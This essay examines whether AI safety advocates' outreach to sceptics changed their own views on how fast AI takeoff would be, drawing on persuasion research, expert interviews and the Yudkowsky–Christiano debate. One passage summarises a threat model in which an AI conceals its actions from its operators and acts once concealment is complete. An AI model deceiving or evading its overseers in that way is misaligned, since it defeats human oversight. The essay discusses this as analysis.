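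Students who wrote for the policy felt more conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But the more conflicted they felt, the less they agreed with the policy afterwards, which fits poorly with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

Dissonance also requires a contradiction between what people say and what they think. Hiding a belief from a legislator who asks about it creates that contradiction, but leaving takeoff out of a lecture doesn't. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contained nothing its authors are known to have disbelieved, so dissonance is a poor explanation for any later change in their views. Thinking up reasons is a better explanation, since it doesn't require anyone to lie.

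### Debaters who come to believe their side

In ordinary politics it is hard to tell whether arguing for a position makes people believe it, because they may have believed it already. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) avoided this problem in *Self-Persuasion* by studying international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. At four tournaments, 473 debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and filled in a survey just before they spoke.

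Debaters answered survey questions about facts that would favour one side of the motion. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, they estimated the chance that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey had said the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that proposing teams would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the results. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

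Before anyone had spoken, the two sides were 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on who would win. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps had changed little, to about 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased about facts, but no less overconfident about their side. Before the debate, the two sides didn't differ reliably in how they divided some money between charities.

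Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the effect arose because debaters spent their preparation time on arguments for one side and failed to allow for this afterwards. Believing one's side may also be useful, because debaters who happened to agree with their side scored higher. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their performance on a test when they knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. This confidence made them more persuasive.

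The effects at the tournaments were only about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Neutral judges gave answers between those of the two sides, so each side had moved by about half of the 7-point gap. A shift of 3.5 points would take a researcher who gives fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance down to 36.5. Bringing her to 10 per cent would take eight or nine such shifts in a row, with none wearing off. Nobody knows whether the effect accumulates this way, because the debaters got a new random side in every round, whereas an advocate may argue for the same side for ten years.

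She would also have to be arguing about takeoff. Someone preparing a speech on accidents collects reasons why accidents matter, and could become more worried about them without becoming less worried about a sudden jump. Arguing for a national system of incident reports comes closer to arguing about takeoff, because the advocate has to explain why small failures would come before large ones, which is partly an argument that change will be gradual.

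Self-persuasion can strengthen belief in any view a person argues for, respectable or not. Yudkowsky has argued for fast takeoff since at least 2008, so he should now be somewhat more confident of it than his arguments justify. If outreach to sceptics pulled some advocates towards slow takeoff, writing for alarmed readers on LessWrong should have pulled others towards fast takeoff.

### Silence that looks like agreement

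The economist Timur Kuran studies what happens when many people hide their views at once. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his distinction between a private preference, which a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference, which the person conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. When many people do this, each sees that others seem content and concludes that they would be dissenting alone.

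Suppose ten researchers all privately think a fast takeoff is likely, and each will say so once enough others have. The first needs nobody to go before her, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second researcher is slightly more timid and needs two people to go first. The first speaks, and nobody follows. All ten still think a fast takeoff is likely, but a visitor would see one researcher with an odd view and nine colleagues who seem to disagree with her.

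This explains how opinion can seem to change suddenly when a few people speak up. It also fits the slow start of ControlAI's campaign in Britain.

In the argument so far, nobody's private belief has changed. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* summarises a further step in Kuran's argument, in which a view that people consider "unthinkable" may eventually become "unthought". If nobody defends the view aloud, people stop hearing the reasons for it, and in time fewer of them hold it even in private. This change would take much longer than an hour-long experiment.

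Machine-learning researchers are better candidates for this than safety advocates. Many of them gave extinction a real probability on a questionnaire, although the public tone of their field was dismissive. Advocates had argued about takeoff speed under their own names since 2008, so anyone could look up whether respected colleagues expected a fast takeoff. Some policy groups in Washington may have been an exception. Wasil found strong pressure there against speaking bluntly, and a new employee might have known colleagues only by their careful public statements.

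### Smoke, embarrassment and fire alarms

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 per cent reported the smoke.

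Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, used this experiment to explain why so few people acted on the danger from AI. He thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it sounds, everybody knows they can leave without embarrassment. He argued that no future event would do the same for AGI, so people waiting for one would act too late. He was answering those who thought useful work was still impossible, and cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as part of his evidence that it was possible.

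He wrote that the "uncertain wobbling feeling" of hesitation comes from worrying that others believe differently, not from worrying that there is no fire. Someone who feels this could mistake embarrassment for doubt. An advocate surrounded by sceptics might then honestly report a lower chance of sudden catastrophe without having heard any new argument against it.

Latané and Darley's figures don't establish this, because they show who acted, not what people believed about the smoke. There are also other explanations, none of which requires anyone to feel ashamed of being afraid. Two calm companions are some evidence that the smoke is harmless. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, suggests that company distracts people or leads them to count on somebody else to deal with the problem.

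Katja Grace (2021) took Yudkowsky to mean that no development would make alarm about AGI socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. She replied that people don't usually escape danger through such a development, and that they often ignore literal fire alarms. According to a reader's summary that accompanies her essay *Beyond fire alarms*, she expects people to respond through "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", in which a few brave people raise the problem early and put up with the embarrassment. She agreed that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but suspected that fear of looking scared was only part of the reason.

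Events since then fit Grace's account better. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people had once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at chess and Go. These passed without general alarm, as Yudkowsky had predicted. But officials did become much more willing to talk about losing control of AI. That took several years, a statement by eminent people, a series of incidents and a lot of lobbying. The release of ChatGPT probably came closest to an alarm, but it didn't settle the argument.

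Advocates who worked among sceptics were in the same position as the student with the two actors. But embarrassment should reduce every kind of alarm, including alarm about a slow catastrophe. It would favour slow takeoff over fast takeoff only to the extent that fast takeoff sounds sillier. When AI Impacts asked researchers what people get wrong about AI, the researchers seldom mentioned suddenness.

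### Newcomers who learn from the public version

Newcomers can also change a field's average belief. Suppose 100 veterans give a fast takeoff a 40 per cent chance on average. Over the next few years 300 people join, having learned about the subject from texts written to reassure sceptics, and they give it 15 per cent. The field's average falls to about 21 per cent, even though the veterans haven't changed their minds and the newcomers haven't deceived themselves.

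The nearest laboratory evidence comes from the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiments in the 1930s, as Echterhoff and colleagues describe them. A still point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. People who judged its movement together soon settled on a shared estimate and stuck to it when they later judged alone. These estimates differed from group to group and often survived as new participants replaced the old ones. But the light wasn't moving, so newcomers had little to go on except what others told them, whereas a newcomer to AI safety can read the arguments and disagree.

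This mechanism depends on a field growing quickly and on recruits reading the outreach material first. It can work without self-deception, lying or even embarrassment, so it assumes less about human psychology than the other mechanisms do. The pilot study by Gates and Burns shows how it could begin, because the reading that researchers liked most contained very little about AI risk. An organiser who chose the syllabus by popularity would give newcomers an unalarming picture of the subject without meaning to hide anything.

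Still, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes no position on takeoff, so a newcomer couldn't have learned a gradual view from it directly. Many people came to the subject through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses an intelligence explosion at length. Newcomers who expect gradual change may have held that view before they read anything, or formed it by watching AI systems improve year by year.

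### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in people's estimates of takeoff speed.

| Mechanism | Whose estimate should move | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Saying is believing | People with no firm view before they began outreach | A larger shift after a warm reception from an audience they trust |
| Cognitive dissonance | People who said in public what they didn't believe | Little or no shift among those who only left things out |
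| Self-persuasion | People who argued about takeoff, towards whichever side they argued for | Blunt advocates becoming more confident of a fast takeoff |
| Preference falsification | At first, nobody | Anonymous answers that differ from public ones, and many people speaking up soon after a few do |
| Embarrassment | People who work among sceptics | Alarm that rises when respected colleagues express it, without new evidence |
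| Introductory texts | Nobody, though the average moves | Newcomers whose views depend on what they read first |

Some of these patterns would be nearly impossible to see at the size the experiments suggest. Suppose advocates' estimates of a fast takeoff have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and outreach lowers them by 3.5 points, as much as a debate moved each side. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent level, a researcher comparing people who did outreach with people who didn't would need

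n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3.5² = 800

people in each group. A 30-point drop, like the one from 40 per cent to 10, would show up with 11. Dated estimates from the same people before and after their outreach would reduce the numbers needed, but a small set of public forecasts could still reveal only a large change.

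## Whether safety advocates' takeoff views followed their outreach

If outreach led advocates to believe in gradual takeoff, they should have begun predicting a slower takeoff after about 2014, and those who spent the most time with sceptics should have shifted the most. They should also give colleagues the same estimate they give the public. Few people have left dated statements about takeoff, so it is easier to rule out a large shift in views than a small one.

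### Gradualists before the outreach

Hanson was already a gradualist in 2008. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares Hanson's picture of AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Hanson was debating Yudkowsky in front of blog readers and had no machine-learning researchers to win over. His version of gradualism wasn't respectable either. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and Alexander, who followed the debate at the time, remembers his ideas seeming a bit weird even then.

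People worried about existential risk knew Hanson's arguments well. MIRI published his debate with Yudkowsky as a book in 2013, and the book lists him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. So the field had ties to a prominent gradualist before it began its outreach to outsiders.

The later record consists of a few individual statements and a set of interviews. A researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024.

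| When | Who | View of takeoff | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson | Gradual, with many firms and inventions contributing | Blog readers |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Fast | Blog readers |
| 2017 | Amodei | Unsure whether AI will shoot past human level | Podcast listeners |
| 2018 | Christiano | Probably slow | People already worried about AI |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | Fast, with ordinary economic growth until the end | Christiano and other colleagues |
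| 2022 | Christiano | About a one in three chance of fast | The author of Astral Codex Ten |
| 2023–24 | 17 experts | Four think a hard takeoff likely, one unlikely | An interviewer |

Nobody in the table moved from fast to slow. Only Yudkowsky and Christiano appear twice, and both ended up close to where they started.

Christiano is the hardest case to judge. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 and published "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018, which fits the idea that his takeoff views followed his outreach. But the essay doesn't show what he believed in 2015, and he may have held the view for years before writing it down.

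Christiano also wrote the essay to persuade people who already shared his worry and expected a fast takeoff. In it, he says that the main disagreement is about what will happen before superintelligent AI exists, not after. A machine-learning researcher who doubted that superintelligence was possible would have found little reassurance in this.

Christiano gave much the same estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff in two different settings. In a conversation with Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, he put it at one in three. In a forum comment after his debate with Yudkowsky, he put it at about 30 per cent, with 10 to 20 per cent for the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. This consistency suggests that he wasn't telling the public one thing and friends another, though neither statement was strictly private.

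The 17 interviews are the closest thing to a survey of the field's views on takeoff, and they don't suggest that gradualism had become the dominant view. Four interviewees thought a hard takeoff likely, and none of them came from MIRI, where nobody was available. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. The interviewer counted only views that came up, so the other twelve people may have had any opinion or none.

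David Krueger, the machine-learning researcher who objected to the word "accident", thought takeoff could be much quicker. He found it highly plausible that the world could go from more or less normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month. If outreach led advocates to expect a slower takeoff, it should have affected Krueger, who works among machine-learning academics and wants to explain the danger to policymakers. He is a clear exception, though one person is only weak evidence.

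Others in AI safety have also denied that the field had settled on gradualism. When a critic of Yudkowsky wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as if continuous progress were the accepted view, a commenter objected that it was "very far from consensus".

### A slow takeoff was an outlandish forecast too

In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He wrote that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerges, "crazy stuff is already happening (and probably everyone is already freaking out)". In 2016 the White House was comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing, so an advocate who wanted officials to think him sensible could have made a milder claim or left out economic growth altogether.

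Yudkowsky's forecast of economic growth was more conventional than Christiano's, and an economist would have found it ordinary up to the day of the catastrophe. The two debated takeoff on a chat server in September 2021, after Yudkowsky had written a running commentary on Christiano's essay. In the commentary, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everybody falls over dead within seconds. At that rate, output rises by about 22 per cent in four years, whereas in Christiano's slow takeoff it doubles.

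To accept Christiano's view, a sceptic therefore has to expect more visible upheaval before superintelligence than under a fast takeoff. He summed this up in a heading, "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky thought this phrasing was disingenuous. He argued that, counting from 2021, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later than people who expect a fast one do. The effects come earlier only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides disagree about that date.

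A slow takeoff may still have sounded better than a fast one to people who accepted that superintelligence was coming. If Christiano's view benefited from seeming more respectable, it probably did so among safety researchers rather than the outsiders they were trying to persuade.

### The charge that gradualism sounds grown-up

One LessWrong commenter has made almost exactly this accusation. In the commenter's view, nobody had refuted the story in which the first general AI suddenly kills everyone, and it was hard to defend mainly because it was "so low-status". The commenter wrote that it sounds like an early draft borrowed from *The Terminator* that the real experts have since outgrown, while a story in which many AI systems gradually become more capable seems more modern and "satisfyingly nuanced".

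This charge concerns takeoff and respectability but not outreach, since the people who look down on the fast story are other safety researchers. The commenter was also describing how the argument feels socially, and added that a reasonable person could believe the slow story for valid reasons. The person whose remark had prompted the exchange replied that they were simply uncertain and found it extremely annoying when people dismissed AI risk for sounding absurd.

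In 2021, Yudkowsky accused Christiano of wishful thinking about how other people would behave. Christiano had written in an essay that everyone would probably be freaking out before the most powerful systems arrived. Yudkowsky answered that governments hadn't reacted to Covid in anything like the way an effective altruist would, and that there is "a pleasure in imagining a world" where a big event proves you right and puts your favourite policies on the table. This is nearly the opposite of accusing Christiano of wanting to sound respectable, because in the fantasy the whole world becomes alarmed. Yudkowsky also noted that he was commenting on the essay in general, not on fast versus slow takeoff.

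Most of his commentary was about the substance. He argued that a system with 95 per cent of the ideas behind a great invention often has far less than 10 per cent of its effect. For instance, he knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

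More recently, Yudkowsky has made a broader accusation that does concern respectability. He wrote that "moderates" are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things", while fitting in has no bearing on what is true. His example of a view that sounded moderate before ChatGPT was "AGI in 2050, 5% risk", which concerns timelines and the probability of disaster, not takeoff speed. His accusation is also more about whom a social circle welcomes than about people changing their minds.

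One observer remarked that many people had shifted from worrying about the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Bostrom to those in Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like", and added "I still don't totally get why". In the first part of that essay, AI systems do what they are told, but pursue easily measured targets instead of what people really want. This is a change in the type of failure people feared, which can happen without a change in how fast they expect AI to improve.

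A researcher who disagreed with Christiano about takeoff explained the shift in views without appealing to respectability. The researcher thought some of it was probably optimism bias, but that Christiano had mostly won by default, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while he kept publishing detailed posts. The researcher had considered writing a point-by-point reply to the takeoff essay but never did, and regarded this partly as a personal failure. Gloor noticed in 2019 that the gradualists had not been properly rebutted and asked for a rebuttal, which fits this account.

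The same discussion shows how hard it would be to measure a shift. The two people disagreed about what the original view had been. One thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom had expected somebody to find a last piece of deep mathematics and build a general AI from it. The other had read them as expecting one project to get ahead by being the first to make an all-out effort. They also noted that Bostrom lists many possibilities in *Superintelligence* without saying which he thinks most likely. One of them also didn't know how many people had changed their minds and how many had joined the field with different views.

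### Accusations of silence

In October 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They said they had met too many people who thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but who wouldn't say so publicly because they thought it infeasible. They said such people argued for milder policies and worried that an extreme demand would damage their credibility. Although these people took care not to say anything false, Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe false things, and lying "for personal gain" because the speakers wanted influence.

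Leahy and Gabe were especially angry about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their systems become more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards aren't good enough. They thought many supporters of these policies privately believed that all progress towards AGI should stop but didn't say so, and they wrote that the "loudest silence" was Christiano's. They complained that, because of this silence, politicians and others had told them they were a minority even among people worried about AI.

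They accuse safety advocates of lacking candour and don't mention takeoff speed. If they are right, this counts against the idea that outreach changes advocates' own beliefs, because the people they describe still held the alarming view after years of saying milder things.

Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often points out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and usually adds that this would be costly and politically difficult.

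Another commenter thought Leahy and Gabe had misread what people believe, and gave rough numbers to show how someone could honestly prefer a milder policy.

| Policy | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None of these | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling up AI systems in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator requires developers to show that their systems are safe | 5% |
| The whole world stops AI-related progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

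The commenter warned that these figures were not well considered, and that they partly reflect how well things must be going in any world that manages to enact such policies. But someone who believes them should campaign for the regulator over the American pause, since it removes 30 points of risk instead of 10. That person would be sincere but would still look to Leahy and Gabe like someone hiding support for a pause. The worldwide stop comes out slightly ahead, so Leahy and Gabe could fairly ask this commenter to say so in public. The commenter agreed that it is good for people to say what ideal policy would look like.

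Others objected to the definition of lying. One pointed out that if you don't mention taking iron supplements once a week, people will predictably believe that you don't take them, yet nobody would call you a liar. In a follow-up, *on lies and liars*, Gabe wrote that it was disappointing to hear people say that lies of omission aren't lies. But the two sides disagreed less than this suggests, since few of the critics defended giving a false impression to someone who asks a direct question.

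### Admissions of caution

The most detailed reply to Leahy and Gabe came from someone who had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. The commenter thought many of these people argued for regulation by warning that AI could help somebody make biological weapons. In the commenter's view, they believed the warning but worried more about AI taking over, which they left out because it was harder to get others to take seriously. The commenter wouldn't call this a lie unless the person also gave a misleading answer to a direct question. The commenter suspected that many would do so, but admitted to having no specific evidence.

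Another commenter thought Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had misrepresented his beliefs at a US Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked him what risk AGI poses and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and recommended measures that would help whether AGI was near or far. The commenter relied on an impression of Matheny's views and quoted no private statement to compare with his testimony. Another reader thought it was a bit of a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Someone can be very worried about AGI and still not know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

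The person who evaluated the grant also explained why established people in Washington discourage newcomers from speaking freely. Suppose some enthusiastic amateurs pitch a licensing scheme to congressional staff and embarrass themselves. If a respected think tank proposes much the same scheme six months later, the staff already associate it with people who wasted their time. This gives advocates a reason to keep their colleagues quiet even if they aren't worried about their own standing.

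A LessWrong moderator who promoted Soares's essay on candour wrote of having been "at times more cautious" in public than they now wished, partly because others had urged caution. This is evidence that pressure to seem respectable affects what people say. It is also evidence that the moderator's beliefs did not change to match their public statements, because they could regret the caution only if they remembered what they had really thought.

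Mild wording can make people seem to have changed their beliefs when they haven't. After Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticised the philosopher Will MacAskill in a post, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, asked Bensinger whether he really didn't understand that MacAskill worries about AI takeover and wants to prevent it, including by regulation. Bensinger replied that he had relied mostly on a short review by MacAskill, which mentioned "governance agendas" only briefly. If Bensinger, who has followed the field for years, could read MacAskill's public writing and think his views were milder than they are, an outsider who tracks the field's beliefs through its published essays will probably think more people have changed their minds than actually have.

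### What the experts regretted

The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The main complaints were:

| Mistake | Number who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leaders | 4 |
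| Neglecting the public and policy | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |

Four of the six who criticised the communication thought some people pushed views that were too extreme or too weird. One of them, Evan Hubinger, thought Leahy's company, Conjecture, was doing outreach badly by attacking sensible proposals, such as responsible scaling policies, for not going far enough. Hubinger worked at Anthropic, which had adopted such a policy. Krueger thought the opposite, that advocates are too scared to say things like "AI might take over".

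None of the experts' main complaints was that the field had talked itself into a comfortable view of takeoff. People may be poor judges of their own self-deception, since they usually think they followed the evidence. But the experts were happy to criticise their colleagues, and self-deception is easier to spot in someone else.

The most relevant complaint is about deference. Four people thought too many in the field adopt the opinions of a small group of leaders, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected many people defer without realising it. If so, a newcomer's view of takeoff could depend mostly on whom they admire. But the leaders named were Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom, who don't agree about takeoff, so deference could have spread either view.

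### The incentive to sound dramatic

Audiences can reward alarming claims as well as cautious ones. In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that people have financial and political reasons to exaggerate how soon advanced AI will arrive, because a technology that seems imminent attracts money and attention. She was writing about timelines, but the same incentive could favour predicting a fast takeoff over a slow one, since a sudden catastrophe makes a more dramatic story.

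Some of the interviewed experts thought dramatic messaging works. Krueger said sensational language gets attention and communicates the concern clearly. Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, thought people should talk about AI in human terms more often, because stories told that way spread. She mentioned Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that frightened people by behaving in an unhinged and very human way.

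An organisation can also have a stake in a particular takeoff speed. MIRI's theoretical work matters most if takeoff is fast, while laboratories that experiment on existing systems can say they are doing the most important safety work if it is slow. A cynic could attribute Yudkowsky's view to MIRI's need for donations as easily as Christiano's to a wish to get on with machine-learning researchers, but the only evidence for either explanation is the incentive itself. Both men have given long technical arguments that anyone can check.

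### Machine learning as the rival explanation

The main alternative to these social explanations is that people changed their views on takeoff because they watched AI improve. Several of the experts interviewed thought older arguments about AI fit modern systems poorly. Jamie Bernardi said people had once expected general AI to reason from first principles, whereas the best current systems get their abilities from enormous amounts of training data. A researcher who came to expect a slower takeoff for this reason would also have moved toward the more respectable view.

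In 2023, a defender of slow takeoff estimated how far such evidence should shift people's views. The calculation assumed that, on the fast view, general AI systems could be earning between 10 million and 10 trillion dollars a year just before growth explodes, with each of the six factors of ten in this range equally likely. On the slow view, revenue passes through the whole range first. The defender guessed that revenue in 2023 would be about 1 billion dollars, two factors of ten above the bottom. The probability of reaching that level before the explosion is only 4/6 on the fast view, so the odds of a fast takeoff should fall by a factor of 1.5. At 100 billion dollars, the probability is 2/6 and the odds should fall by a factor of 3 from their starting value. Someone who began with even odds should give a fast takeoff a probability of 40 per cent at 1 billion dollars and 25 per cent at 100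 billion.

A defender of fast takeoff replied that the calculation relied on a prediction they had never made. They didn't think language models were early versions of AGI, so their view of takeoff implied nothing about how much money such models would make, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Only people who think today's systems will grow into the dangerous ones should change their views because of the calculation.

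The same progress persuaded others that takeoff would be faster. The researcher who thought Christiano had won by default pointed out that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out about a year apart and each was much better than the last. At that pace, AI would pass through the range of human ability quickly. The researcher also thought AGI was probably coming soon, which would leave little time for the economy to transform first.

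In his 2021 commentary, Yudkowsky made a small concession to the gradualists because of machine learning. He allowed that the usual way of training large models follows a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, at least for systems like GPT-3. Nobody has collected the estimates that would show whether outreach changed anyone's views more than this kind of evidence did.
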